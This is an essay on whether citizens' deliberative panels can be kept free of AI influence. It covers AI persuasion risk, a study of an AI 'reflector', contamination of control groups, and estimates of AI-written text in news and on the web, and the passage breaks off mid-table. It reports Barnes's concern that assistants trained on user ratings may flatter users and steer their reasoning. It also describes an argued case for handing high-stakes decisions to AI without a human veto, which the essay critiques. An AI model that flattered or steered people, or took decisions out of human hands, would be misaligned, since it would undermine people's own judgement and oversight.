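# Can a Deliberative Panel Stay Free of AI Influence?

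## Why anyone would want a panel that does not use AI

An AI-free panel is a group of people who deliberate on a public or moral question without help from AI. Its conclusions are compared with those of an assisted panel, a similar group that uses an AI system as its adviser, facilitator or summariser. The idea combines two older practices. Governments have for decades asked small groups of citizens to study a question and recommend an answer, and researchers have for much longer compared treated groups with untreated ones to find out what a treatment does.

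### Mini-publics and sortition

Political scientists call such a group of citizens a mini-public. Citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries are the common forms. Organisers usually choose members by lottery, known as sortition, with quotas so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and similar respects. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, describes a two-stage lottery. A public authority invites a very large number of people at random, and a second draw fills the seats from those who volunteer. The OECD counted 716 such exercises in 28 member countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 participants.

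Ireland ran one of the best-known deliberative panels. Its Citizens' Assembly had 99 members and a chairperson, and met on twelve weekends between October 2016 and April 2018, according to OECD's *The Irish Citizens' Assembly*. The most divisive of its five topics was the Eighth Amendment, the clause of the Irish constitution that acknowledged the right to life of the unborn and so restricted legal abortion. Carnegie UK's *Citizens' Assembly of Ireland* (2026) records that this topic took five of the weekends. Members heard and questioned lawyers, doctors, campaigners and people with experience of the issue, talked in small groups with a trained facilitator, and then voted. Sixty-four per cent voted for change. After a parliamentary committee considered the proposal, the country voted on it in May 2018, and 66.4 per cent were in favour.

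The organisers worried about outside influence, and *About the 2016 – 2018 Citizens' Assembly* lists their precautions. They threatened to exclude any person or organisation that contacted a member to sway their views. Members agreed not to give interviews or post on social media about a topic while it was under discussion. A group of academics and practitioners advised on the background material and on which experts to invite. None of the seventeen rules limited what members read or watched at home between the weekends.

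### The worry about steering

Members of a mini-public have a lot to absorb. The Irish assembly, for example, received about 15,000 public submissions. An AI adviser would clearly help by summarising them or answering members' questions late at night. The fear is that it would also steer members, that is, move them towards conclusions they would not have reached by their own reasoning, whether or not anyone intended it.

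The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes expressed that fear early, in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), about a year before the release of ChatGPT. Most writing on AI risk at the time dealt with alignment, the problem of building systems that pursue the aims people want. Barnes thought that engineers might solve alignment in a narrow sense, so that no system was working against its users, but that persuasive systems might still harm "our reflection procedure", the way people work out what they think and value.

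AI can influence people's opinions without anyone intending it to. If a company trains an assistant on its customers' ratings, and customers rate agreement highly, the training favours a system that tells people what they want to hear. Barnes imagined assistants that had learned to give compelling arguments for the user's present opinion and weak ones for the opposing view. Trust would also build up without anyone planning it. A person finds that the assistant is right about everyday matters they can check, starts to rely on it for matters they can't check, and in time lets it summarise the news.

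Barnes had plenty of doubts. People evolved among others who were trying to manipulate them, so there should be few easy tricks left to discover. Political canvassing has small effects, and only about 5 per cent of Americans changed their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. Barnes gave a 30 per cent chance that a trusted assistant of this kind would be technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, but called the figures "very made-up". Barnes also guessed that persuasion as a separate threat was perhaps ten times smaller than ordinary alignment failure. But the evidence on canvassing concerns brief contact with strangers. Barnes thought a charismatic and opinionated spouse was a better comparison for long, personal contact. An adviser that worked with a panel over many months would fall somewhere between a canvasser and a spouse.

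The stakes are largest for the long reflection, the proposal that humanity deliberate at length about what is valuable before making irreversible choices such as how to settle space. According to EA Forum's *Long reflection*, its advocates include the philosophers Toby Ord, who has suggested it last centuries or more, and William MacAskill, who has suggested perhaps a million years.

### Asking the same question twice

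The phrase "would not have reached" makes the definition of steering hard to apply, because once a panel has used an adviser, nobody can observe the same people reaching a conclusion without it. Medicine has the same problem, since a patient who recovers after taking a drug might have recovered anyway. Researchers usually solve it with a control group. They give the drug to a randomly chosen half of the patients and a dummy pill to the other half, and otherwise treat everyone alike. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference between them that is too large to be luck must come from the drug.

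In principle, the same procedure works for panels. Organisers recruit one pool of people by lot, split it at random, and give both halves the same question, briefing papers, experts and time, but only one half gets the AI adviser. If 70 per cent of the assisted panel ends up supporting a proposal and 55 per cent of the AI-free panel does, the best estimate of the adviser's effect is 15 percentage points.

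Two panels of 99 people drawn from an evenly divided public would often differ by several points in their levels of support by chance, even if neither had an adviser. A gap of up to about 14 points would be unremarkable. The true margin is wider because members who talk to each other for weeks tend to move together. Researchers can therefore detect only a large effect from one pair of panels, and they need many groups to detect a smaller one.

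A gap is not always a sign of harm, since an adviser that corrected a widespread factual mistake would produce one, and most people would call that help. Barnes's flattering assistant, on the other hand, might produce no gap in the average, because it would push supporters and opponents further into the positions they already held. To detect that, organisers have to record each member's opinion at the start and end, and compare how far people moved.

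### An experiment with two unassisted conditions

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind. Researchers from Google DeepMind and MIT recruited Americans through the online platform Prolific, and 1,173 of them completed the study in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people on Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public places.

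Everyone first read a short neutral briefing and rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. For the next seven minutes, each member of 128 groups chatted with an AI "reflector", a chatbot instructed to stay neutral, keep its replies to two or three sentences, and help people separate what they knew from what they were assuming. Meanwhile, members of 132 groups worked alone, writing answers to the questions the chatbot was meant to explore, and the remaining 131 groups watched an irrelevant video. After another survey, the three members of each group discussed the policy by text for ten minutes without AI, then gave their opinions a final time.

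The main outcome was the quality of the discussion. Li and colleagues scored every message on the Discourse Quality Index, which gives credit for things like justifying a claim, treating counterarguments with respect and looking for common ground. Groups that had used the reflector scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. These are small to moderate effects; the first means that about 62 per cent of the reflector groups did better than the median video group. Writing alone made no detectable difference. The benefit came from the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start. In the 88 groups without opposing views, the three conditions scored much the same.

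The same language model, Google's Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and graded the messages, so its scores may have been biased towards a style of argument that the chatbot had drawn out of people. When a second Google model regraded everything, its group scores correlated with the first set at 0.88. Human raters graded a sample of 108 messages, and their scores correlated less closely with the model's, at 0.70 for the total score and close to zero for respect for groups.

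The opinion ratings matter more for judging steering. Seven minutes with the chatbot led 30.1 per cent of people to change their rating, against 23.0 per cent after writing and 17.4 per cent after the video. If Li and colleagues had run only the chatbot condition, the 30.1 per cent might have looked alarming, and they would have had nothing to compare it with. With the other conditions, they could see that people in the video groups caught up during the discussion. Over the whole session, the average person moved 0.73 points on the seven-point scale with the chatbot, 0.76 after writing and 0.79 after the video, and the direction of movement did not differ between conditions either. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people.

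That seems a fair reading for this chatbot and these three policies, but we can infer little from it about ordinary assistants. Li and colleagues designed their chatbot to be neutral and to avoid giving information, and they point out that commercial models exist to answer questions.

### The case for handing the decision to AI

Some writers see much less need for a human check. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that humanity should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reason about ethics and revise their values as they learn. The essay argues that AI could in principle be far more virtuous than we are, because people can build it with moral aims in mind, whereas evolution produced us without any. AI could also be more intelligent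 and fast enough to keep up with very rapid technological change. Almost every past society did things that now look monstrous, and it would be odd if ours were an exception.

Under the proposal, the handoff should wait for strong evidence that the systems are not scheming. The systems should also have shown skill at philosophy, stable preferences and a willingness to change their minds for good reasons, and have a record of sound decisions where less was at stake. Before the handoff, people should spend a period making the important decisions in consultation with AI.

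Bentham's Bulldog rejects a permanent human veto. Giving an amateur a veto over chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve his play. People would also use the veto in the wrong places, because the moral errors that survive are the ones they are least willing to correct. On this view, if the two panels reached different conclusions, that would count against the AI-free one.

Anyone can establish that Carlsen is better at chess than an amateur by counting wins, without trusting Carlsen's opinion, but ethics has no equivalent count. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that ethics is harder to verify than many other subjects, and suggests, among other tests, asking professional philosophers whether AI has overtaken the best humans in their field. That survey is informative only if the philosophers' standards are still their own, and an AI-free panel is supposed to supply such independent standards.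 The same need arises during the consultation period, when people would still be deciding, but on AI advice, and would have reason to ask how much of the decision was theirs.

In a 2018 interview reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill took nearly the opposite line, saying it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. MacAskill preferred that AI systems do moral philosophy and offer arguments while people make the judgements, or at least that any transfer of decisions be very gradual. This is the assisted panel on the scale of a civilisation, and its most obvious weakness is that the AI could steer people's judgements. In a later essay, *For A Deep Reflection*, Bentham's Bulldog adds that AI might compress the long reflection, achieving more in a few years than unaided people could in a thousand. An unaided panel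 could hardly keep pace with that, so any comparison between assisted and unaided panels would have to focus on a few questions or happen early.

### Members who already live with AI

Li and colleagues kept AI out of their two unassisted conditions for a session of about half an hour. At the end, they asked all participants whether they had looked for outside information during the study, with a search engine or another AI, but did not ask about the weeks before.

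A mini-public that meets over many weekends has this problem on a larger scale. Many of its members will use chatbots at work or at home. Others will read news that a reporter drafted with a chatbot, or discuss the question with a spouse who has already asked one about it. The organisers can keep AI out of the meeting room, but these influences will have shaped members' opinions before they arrive, and members return to them between weekends. If AI has already moved the AI-free panel in the same direction as the adviser moves the assisted one, the two panels may well agree, and the organisers could take their agreement as evidence that the adviser steers nobody.

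## What counts as contamination

Medical researchers use the word contamination when some people in a control group receive the treatment being tested. In *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, Magill, Knight and colleagues (2019) examined 234 mental health trials of treatments such as talking therapy and patient education. Most gave no figure for contamination. In 23 trials, researchers had counted the control patients who received the treatment. The median share was 13 per cent, and in a quarter of those trials it was about a third or more.

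In a therapy trial, it is fairly easy to tell whether someone has had the therapy. It is harder to tell whether a panel is free of AI influence, because many members will have encountered something like the AI adviser being tested, though almost never that particular adviser. Describing their possible exposure takes four terms.

Assistance is help from an AI system with the panel's own work, such as a summary of the evidence for a member. Exposure is any contact with AI output. It includes direct use, where a member asks the system questions, and ambient exposure, where the output reaches them through news, search results or other people. Influence is a change in what a person believes or how they reason that results from exposure. Contamination is influence on the AI-free panel that distorts the comparison its organisers want to make.

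A member who reads an AI-written news story and soon forgets it has been exposed to AI but not influenced by it. If a chatbot talked a member into a new diet, it influenced them, but a panel on facial recognition can ignore that. People may also fail to notice exposure. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026), a review of research on online platforms, lists generated text, suggested replies, the ranking of posts and moderation decisions as forms of exposure. A person can therefore be exposed without reading anything AI wrote, for example when an AI-curated feed leaves out half of an argument.

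Organisers can watch for AI assistance in the meeting room and ask about exposure to AI, but they can't observe steering or AI's influence on any one person. Any workable rule therefore has to restrict use or exposure, and it will exclude some people whom AI never influenced.

### Five routes into the panel

The most obvious route is secret use during the panel, such as when a member asks a chatbot about the panel's question on the train home. The best evidence on how often people do this comes from online studies. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users against the studies they had completed on Prolific. ChatGPT had helped with 1 per cent of about 713,000 submissions, counting both permitted and forbidden help, and 21 people accounted for 64 per cent of the cases.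 Sixty-eight per cent of the users had used ChatGPT for a submission at least once, though users had completed about 1,750 studies each on average. In 60 cases the study's instructions had clearly prohibited AI, and the researchers running those studies paid for all 60 submissions.

The 1 per cent figure is probably too low for a panel. Sehgal and colleagues counted only studies of up to two hours, and found that AI help was more common in the longer and better-paid ones. A citizens' assembly may last for months, and a member who consults a chatbot just once can bring its argument into the discussion. In 55 per cent of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied an answer about an attitude, preference or other personal matter, which is the kind of answer a panel exists to collect.

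Earlier direct use is different because the member talked to a chatbot before the organisers drew their name, so nobody broke a rule. Medical researchers can often turn away patients who have already had the treatment, but organisers who turned away everyone who had used a chatbot would lose a large part of the public. When Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers without screening them for AI use, about 63 per cent reported using ChatGPT at least weekly.

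Ambient exposure continues throughout the panel unless the organisers isolate the members. Magill and colleagues found a counterpart in medicine, which they call background noise, where control patients come across the treatment because it already exists to some extent in the health system. Researchers raised this concern in only 5 of the 234 trials. It is likely to matter far more to an AI-free panel, because AI-written text is much more common than a course of therapy.

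AI can also enter through the materials, if a civil servant drafts the briefing paper with a chatbot or an expert uses one to prepare slides. The medical counterpart is a therapist who treats both groups and lets the new method slip into the old one. The most common concern in the review, found in 82 trials, was staff giving the treatment to control patients. Materials reach every member at once, so a slant in them will not average out across the group, but organisers control them more fully than anything else members read.

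Finally, members influence each other. *Set up and assessment of progression criteria for internal pilots* describes a trial of toothbrushing reminders in schools, in which one year group received text messages and another year group in the same school was the control. The researchers worried that control pupils would hear the others discussing the messages and look for something similar. Experimenters call this kind of influence, from exposed people to unexposed ones, spillover. It is an accident in a trial, but panel members are meant to persuade each other, so one person's conversation with a chatbot can become the argument that the whole table discusses.

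### What carries over from online research

Psychologists have already classified AI contamination, but with anonymous online studies in mind. Lin's review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026, *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*) distinguishes three pathways: full delegation, partial mediation and spillover. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) define the same terms at length in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*. In full delegation, an AI agent completes the whole study for the participant. In partial mediation, the participant answers with some help from AI, perhaps to translate a question or polish the wording. Spillover is broader here than in the toothbrushing trial. It covers changes in people's behaviour that come from expecting AI, from having used it elsewhere, or from shifting norms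 about when its use is acceptable.

Full delegation hardly applies to a panel that meets in person, because members have to be there and talk, but it remains possible if the panel deliberates by text. Partial mediation applies mostly between meetings, when members read and prepare at home. Spillover in the wide sense applies almost unchanged. A member who suspects that a neighbour's polished speech came from a chatbot may discount it, even if the suspicion is wrong. Rules against AI can make this worse. Rilla and colleagues warn that reminders not to use AI can draw attention to it and make participants suspicious of each other. Members who know they are in the AI-free group may also avoid phrases that sound like a chatbot's.

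Lin also sorts studies into three zones of vulnerability. Text-heavy tasks are at highest risk, psychological tests that run in a web browser are an emerging concern, and settings with supervision or identity checks are at lower risk. A citizens' assembly has both supervision and identity checks, but these only lower the risk that a machine produces a participant's answers. A facilitator who watches a member write an opinion by hand knows that the member wrote it, but not whether the member would have held that opinion without AI.

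### Three standards and some hard cases

"AI-free" could mean at least three things. The weakest standard requires only that members use no AI during the panel. A stricter one requires that they have had no contact with AI on the panel's question, before or during the panel. The strictest requires that they have had no contact with AI at all.

| Case | No use during the panel | No AI contact with the question | No AI contact at all |
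|---|---|---|---|
| A spellchecker corrects a member's notes | Depends on the tool | Meets it, unless the tool changes the argument | Fails if the tool uses AI |
| A member opens an AI search summary about the question by mistake | Arguable | Fails | Fails |
| A member discussed the question with a chatbot a month before the panel | Meets it | Fails | Fails |
| A member's spouse had that conversation and passed on the gist | Meets it | Fails, perhaps without the member knowing | Fails |
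| A member learned a habit of reasoning from an AI tutor | Meets it | Meets it | Fails |

Spellcheckers are hard to classify because the term covers both tools that compare each word with a dictionary and tools that rewrite whole paragraphs. Organisers would do better to ask what the tool contributed than whether its maker calls it AI. A suggested sentence may add something to an argument, which a corrected spelling does not, and Rilla and colleagues cite evidence that suggested wording can change people's tone even after they stop using the tool.

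Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT*, watched ten student programmers change an unfamiliar piece of software, five with ChatGPT and five without any AI assistant. They barred the second group even from the AI overviews in web searches, but one participant opened two by mistake. The researchers kept this person in the study because they had only skimmed the overviews and seemed to find them unhelpful. They therefore judged the breach by its influence, although the rule banned any exposure. That was reasonable because they had a screen recording and the participant was thinking aloud, whereas panel organisers would usually have only the panel member's word. The researchers also had a practical reason to be lenient, since excluding one person would have left only four in the group.

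The weakest standard looks inadequate for the member who talked to a chatbot a month ago, because that member got much the same help as the assisted panel, only earlier, and broke no rules. The stricter standard has limits too. A member can truthfully report no contact with AI on the question and still repeat a chatbot's argument, having heard it from their spouse over dinner and taken it to be the spouse's own.

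The habit of reasoning is the hardest case because it isn't tied to the panel's question. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 349 people worked through eleven fraction problems with an AI assistant, then had three more without it. A control group of 318 did all fourteen alone. The help left people less persistent and worse at working unaided. Fractions are very different from public policy, and the experiment tells us little about habits that last for years. Still, it is plausible from this result that AI can change how people approach a problem they have never discussed with it. The change could also be for the better. An AI tutor might teach a teenager to look for the best objection to their own view, and most organisers would be glad to have that person on a panel.

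### Two questions that need different controls

Whether any of these cases is contamination depends on what the organisers want to find out. Medical statisticians make this explicit by specifying an estimand, a precise statement of the quantity a trial is meant to estimate. *A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation* gives the example of a pain trial in which patients agree not to take other painkillers, but some take them anyway. If researchers want to know what happens when doctors prescribe the treatment to real patients, who will sometimes take other pills, they use the pain scores as they are. If they want to know what the treatment would do if nobody took anything else, they set aside the scores recorded after the extra pills.

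The organisers of an AI-free panel might ask what the adviser adds to ordinary AI exposure. A government needs to know this when deciding whether to buy an adviser for its citizens' assemblies. The right control for this question is a group of people who live as they normally do and lack only the adviser, like Li and colleagues' unassisted groups.

In medicine the equivalent is a "usual care" control, in which patients get the care they would have received without the trial. Turner, Huntley and colleagues (2024), in *Defining usual care comparators when designing pragmatic trials of complex health interventions*, point out that usual care differs between patients, practitioners and places, and changes over time. Researchers can standardise it, but then it may no longer resemble everyday practice. Ordinary AI exposure varies in the same ways and probably changes faster. If people normally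 ask a chatbot about difficult questions, then secretly doing so at home between meetings is part of ordinary life, and a strict ban makes the control group less ordinary. But if organisers allow it, they are comparing an official AI adviser with private chatbot use.

Organisers might instead ask what AI as a whole has done to our judgement, as someone worried about AI steering a whole civilisation would. They can't answer this with a control group that has ordinary exposure to AI, because random assignment gives both panels the same exposure on average, and the effects of that exposure largely cancel in the comparison. The control would have to be people whom AI has not influenced, which implies the strictest standard or some substitute for it, such as opinions recorded before AI was common. The middle standard suits the narrower question of what AI has done to opinion on one topic.

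Organisers should therefore say which control they mean. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a template for reporting results that names the people, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the period and the counterfactual, meaning the comparison condition. It also notes that many thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities don't specify whether the human baseline already has AI help. A panel report that said only "compared with a panel without AI" would have the same gap.

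### Whether AI-shaped thinking is now simply normal

Lin, like Rilla and colleagues, ends by asking when AI's role in human thinking stops being contamination and becomes part of the baseline. Someone could use this question to argue that an AI-free panel has nothing to keep out.

The argument starts from the premise that nobody has ever reasoned unaided. People think with facts and arguments that they got from school, newspapers, friends and search engines, and assemblies don't exclude them for it. This is true, so "their own reasoning" can't mean reasoning that nobody else has influenced. But researchers who want to know how a newspaper affects its readers need a comparison group of otherwise similar people who don't read that newspaper, not people who have never read anything.

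The next premise is that AI is now one of the ordinary sources. Rilla and colleagues expect that using language models to think, write and solve problems may become the norm. How far this has already happened is an empirical question, but suppose it has.

Another premise is that a control group should consist of people as they are. A citizen whom AI had never influenced would represent today's public poorly, as would someone who had never watched television. If these premises are right, AI influence on the control group reflects the population, and organisers who tried to remove it would make their panel less representative.

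The last premise holds if the organisers want to know what an adviser adds, but fails if they want to know what AI has done to our judgement, because how common an influence is does not show what it does. If every house in a town had lead pipes, residents with lead in their blood would be typical, and doctors testing a new medicine on the town's population would be right to include them. But doctors studying the effects of lead could not use those residents as their unexposed group.

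A defender of the argument could answer that the larger question has no clear meaning, because a public without AI would have different news, schooling and work, and perhaps we cannot say what "our" judgement would have been in that world. This is partly right, and the difficulty will grow as children learn to reason with AI from the start. For now, it is a reason to ask narrower questions, such as how opinion on one issue differs between people with more and less exposure to AI, or between this year and a date before chatbots were common.

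Organisers who accept ordinary exposure as the baseline also have to account for the baseline moving. Suppose each year's adviser shifts panels two points further in one direction than ordinary exposure does, and the public then absorbs the shift through news and conversation. Every annual comparison would show a gap of two points, which seems tolerable, but after ten years public opinion would have moved by twenty.

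## How much AI-shaped material reaches a person

Organisers who accept ordinary AI exposure as their baseline need to know how large it is and how much it differs between members. Headlines about the share of the web written by AI are a poor guide, because people read some pages far more than others. A person who reads one national newspaper and a person who types forty questions a day into a search engine see very different amounts of AI text.

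### An exposure index

An exposure index puts a number on this. It is the share of a person's information diet, meaning everything they read, watch and hear over a period, that AI has shaped. To calculate it, an organiser lists the person's sources, such as a local paper, television news and a search engine, and finds out how many minutes the person spends on each in a typical week. Dividing each figure by the total gives the source's weight. The organiser then needs the probability that an item from each source is AI-shaped, which has to come from an audit of that source. The index is the weighted sum:

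E = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here w is a source's share of the person's time, and p is the share of its items that AI has shaped. If someone spends three-quarters of their time on a source where p is 4 per cent and the rest on one where it is 40 per cent, the index is 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.40, or 13 per cent, and most of that comes from the source they use less.

"AI-shaped" can mean that AI wrote an item, edited it or selected it for the reader. Selection is best calculated separately, since a feed can consist entirely of human writing that an algorithm chose. A panel studying one topic also needs an index for that topic, because a member who reads AI-written weather reports daily may have seen nothing by AI on abortion law. Even then the index measures only exposure, and one persuasive article may change a member's mind more than a year of weather reports.

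### Newspapers

The most detailed figures for newspapers come from an audit led by the University of Maryland. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 American papers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. The researchers used software to download up to 50 recent articles from each paper's news feed about twice a week, then ran the text through Pangram, a commercial detector that labels text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram.

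Pangram detected AI use in about 9 per cent of the articles, labelling 5.2 per cent as AI-generated and 3.9 per cent as mixed. The share was 1.7 per cent at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent at smaller ones. The gap narrows if every newspaper counts equally, regardless of how many articles it published, with averages of 5.0 per cent at the larger newspapers and 8.5 per cent at the smaller ones.

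The share of articles flagged also varies by subject, owner and language. Pangram flagged 27.7 per cent of weather articles and 16.1 per cent of those on science and technology, but only 5.2 per cent of those on crime and justice. The share was 20.9 per cent at papers belonging to Boone Newsmedia and below 2 per cent at several other chains. It was 31.0 per cent for articles in languages other than English, most of them Spanish, and 8.0 per cent for those in English. An organiser should therefore look up the papers that members read, and expect exposure to differ between the groups the quotas are meant to balance.

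Russell and colleagues also collected 44,803 opinion pieces that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published between August 2022 and September 2025. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.5 per cent of these papers' opinion pieces but only 0.7 per cent of their news. Most people who wrote flagged pieces were occasional guests, such as politicians, executives and scientists, rather than staff columnists. This makes it harder to keep a panel free of AI influence, because opinion pieces are written to persuade, and even a member who reads only a careful national paper will come across some that AI helped to write.

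Readers seldom have any way of knowing whether an article was written with AI. When the researchers checked 100 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, only five disclosed the use of AI, and 91 of the newspapers had no public policy on it. In the version Russell and colleagues published in 2026, AI-generated articles were 8.2 times more likely than human-written ones to contain hallucinated claims, meaning claims a model had made up.

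### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

All these percentages are shares of articles that a detector flagged. Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves alone. The measured share therefore has two parts, the AI texts it caught and the human texts it flagged by mistake:

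measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic values for a worked case. Open Pangram, a free relative of the commercial detector, caught 72.5 per cent of fully AI-generated English test texts. It also flagged 4.5 per cent of English web pages from before 2022, almost none of which can have contained AI text, so its specificity was 95.5 per cent. If this detector flags 20 per cent of a source's articles, the true share of AI-generated articles is (0.20 + 0.955 − 1) / (0.725 + 0.955 − 1) = 0.155 / 0.68, or about 23 per cent.

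If the classifier flags 5 per cent, the same calculation gives 0.7 per cent, so nearly all the flags are mistakes. With these values, the raw figure overstates AI use when the true share is below about 14 per cent and understates it above that. This is a reason for caution about low estimates. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026), for example, estimates that a language model rewrote or revised about 2.5 per cent of articles at a group of Turkish news outlets. A classifier that wrongly flagged one human article in forty would produce the same figure even if the outlets used no AI.

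A detector's error rates also have to be measured on the kind of text under study. Visokay and colleagues set their detector to flag 1 per cent of human-written test texts, but on real pages from before 2022 it flagged 4.5 per cent of those in English and 28.5 per cent of those that mixed English with another language. Its measured sensitivity was 89.9 per cent, but fell when they excluded test texts that overlapped with its training data.

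The commercial detector Pangram produces far fewer false positives. Its makers report a rate of about one in 100,000 on news text. Visokay and colleagues provide some independent support, finding that a later version flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022. In the newspaper audit, Pangram flagged 0.1 per cent of opinion pieces from late 2022, when hardly anyone had access to ChatGPT. False positives can therefore explain only a small part of even the 0.7 per cent flagged on the big papers' news pages.

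AI-generated articles that the detector misses are the larger worry. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the pages that AI search engines cite, reports a test of Pangram on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists and experts had documented as AI-generated. Pangram flagged 58, or 55 per cent. If it caught the same share of AI-generated newspaper articles, the 9.1 per cent in the Maryland audit would imply a true share of about 16.5 per cent. That estimate is probably too high, since people may have written some of the articles on those seven sites.

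Comparing detectors with each other helps only a little. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 flagged 95 per cent of the articles that a recent version of Pangram had labelled as AI, and 1.8 per cent of those it had labelled as human. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 78 per cent and 0.5 per cent respectively. But two detectors can agree because they miss the same articles, and Visokay and colleagues found this overlap in the AI texts that their detectors missed.

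### The web

Visokay and colleagues estimated that about 24 per cent of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. The researchers analysed 5.1 million pages from January 2019 to August 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots. They scored every page with Open Pangram and the English pages with a second detector too, estimated the detectors' error rates along with the AI share, and weighted the results to match the whole archive.

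The share of AI text in a person's reading depends on which sites they visit. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by how many important sites link to them. In the top tier, which includes Wikimedia and the *Financial Times*, 11.6 per cent of pages contained AI text. In the bottom tier of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, 27.5 per cent did. The figure was 29.5 per cent for .com addresses and about 6 per cent for .gov and .edu. Over the whole period the top tier held only 4 per cent of the pages, but someone following links at random would have spent 30 per cent of their time there, so weighting pages by that time would lower the 24 per cent figure. Real people don't follow links at random, and many rarely leave a few favourite sites, so a panel member's own browsing record would be a better source of weights.

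Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) gives a much lower estimate from the same archive. Pew ran Open Pangram on 490,000 English pages, 10,000 from each of 49 snapshots. About 10 per cent of the July 2026 pages showed strong signs of AI authorship, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33 per cent for English pages alone. The two figures measure different things, since Pew reported raw flags, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for missed texts and left out pages with under 500 characters. They calculate that the detector would flag 13 to 19 per cent of English pages if they counted every page, which is much closer to Pew's figure.

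Pew also found signs of AI on more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. A panel member reading up on a current question will mostly find recent pages, so this figure is probably closer to what they see.

### Social media and video

Both web audits leave out most of social media, because crawlers can't reach pages behind a login and detectors are unreliable on short posts. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of how platforms label AI content under EU law, reports that AI or other digital tools had made or manipulated 177 (35 per cent) of 500 posts that researchers checked by hand. The researchers had found posts by searching for keywords, some of them about AI, so this figure can't be used to estimate the share in an ordinary feed. Among posts found through keywords for risks to society, an average of 9 per cent carried an AI label. That is a minimum for the share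 of AI content in those posts, since platforms fail to label many AI posts.

The figures for video are even harder to use. *Measured from the feed* (2026) adds up the counts that video generators publish to get about 6.2 billion AI videos a year, more than half of them from Grok Imagine. Many of these may never be watched. An organiser needs to know what share of viewing time goes to AI video, and the number of videos made is almost no help in estimating it.

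### What people notice

The simplest way to learn about panel members' exposure to AI text is to ask them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults conducted in February 2026. When asked whether they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 60 per cent said yes, 30 per cent said no and 10 per cent were unsure. Only 49 per cent said they ever used a chatbot, so at least 11 per cent read the summaries but did not use chatbots. A panel of people who never use chatbots could therefore still include many who read AI summaries.

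These answers don't show how much AI material people see, because the word "ever" means that a person who glanced at one summary last year and a person who reads twenty a day both say yes. In the ChatGPT histories that Sehgal and colleagues examined, the share of people who had ever used ChatGPT for an online study was nearly seventy times the share of studies for which it was used.

Survey questions about how often people interact with AI capture only the contact they recognise. In the Pew survey, 36 per cent of adults thought they interacted with AI several times a day or more, up from 28 per cent in December 2022, while 34 per cent thought they did so less than several times a week. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29 per cent named chatbots, 3 per cent search engines, and 2 per cent news and information. Someone thinking of chatbots won't count the local paper,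 and if that paper discloses its use of AI as rarely as the papers in the Maryland audit, they usually won't know it uses AI.

Logs avoid both problems. With a member's consent, software on their phone and computer can record which pages they open and for how long, and whether a search produced an AI summary. The organisers can then run a detector on the text. But in a log, a page left open looks the same as one read closely, and people who agree to logging may differ from those who refuse. Logs also miss television, conversation and print, and Russell and colleagues found that newspapers printed many of the AI-generated articles as well as posting them online. A sensible compromise would be to log a few volunteers for two weeks while they also fill in a questionnaire, and use the differences between their logs and their answers to adjust everyone else's answers.

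### Two invented readers

Suppose Ruth and Daniel each spend an hour a day reading the news and looking things up. Ruth spends most of hers on a local paper. Daniel uses a search engine throughout the day, for work and out of curiosity, and reads both the AI summaries and the commercial websites they link to. The shares of AI-written text below come from the audits by Russell and colleagues and by Visokay and colleagues, except for AI summaries, which are counted as 100 per cent AI-written.

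| Reader | Source | Minutes a day | AI share | AI minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Local paper | 40 | 9.3% | 3.7 |
| Ruth | National paper | 10 | 1.7% | 0.2 |
| Ruth | Government websites | 10 | 5.8% | 0.6 |
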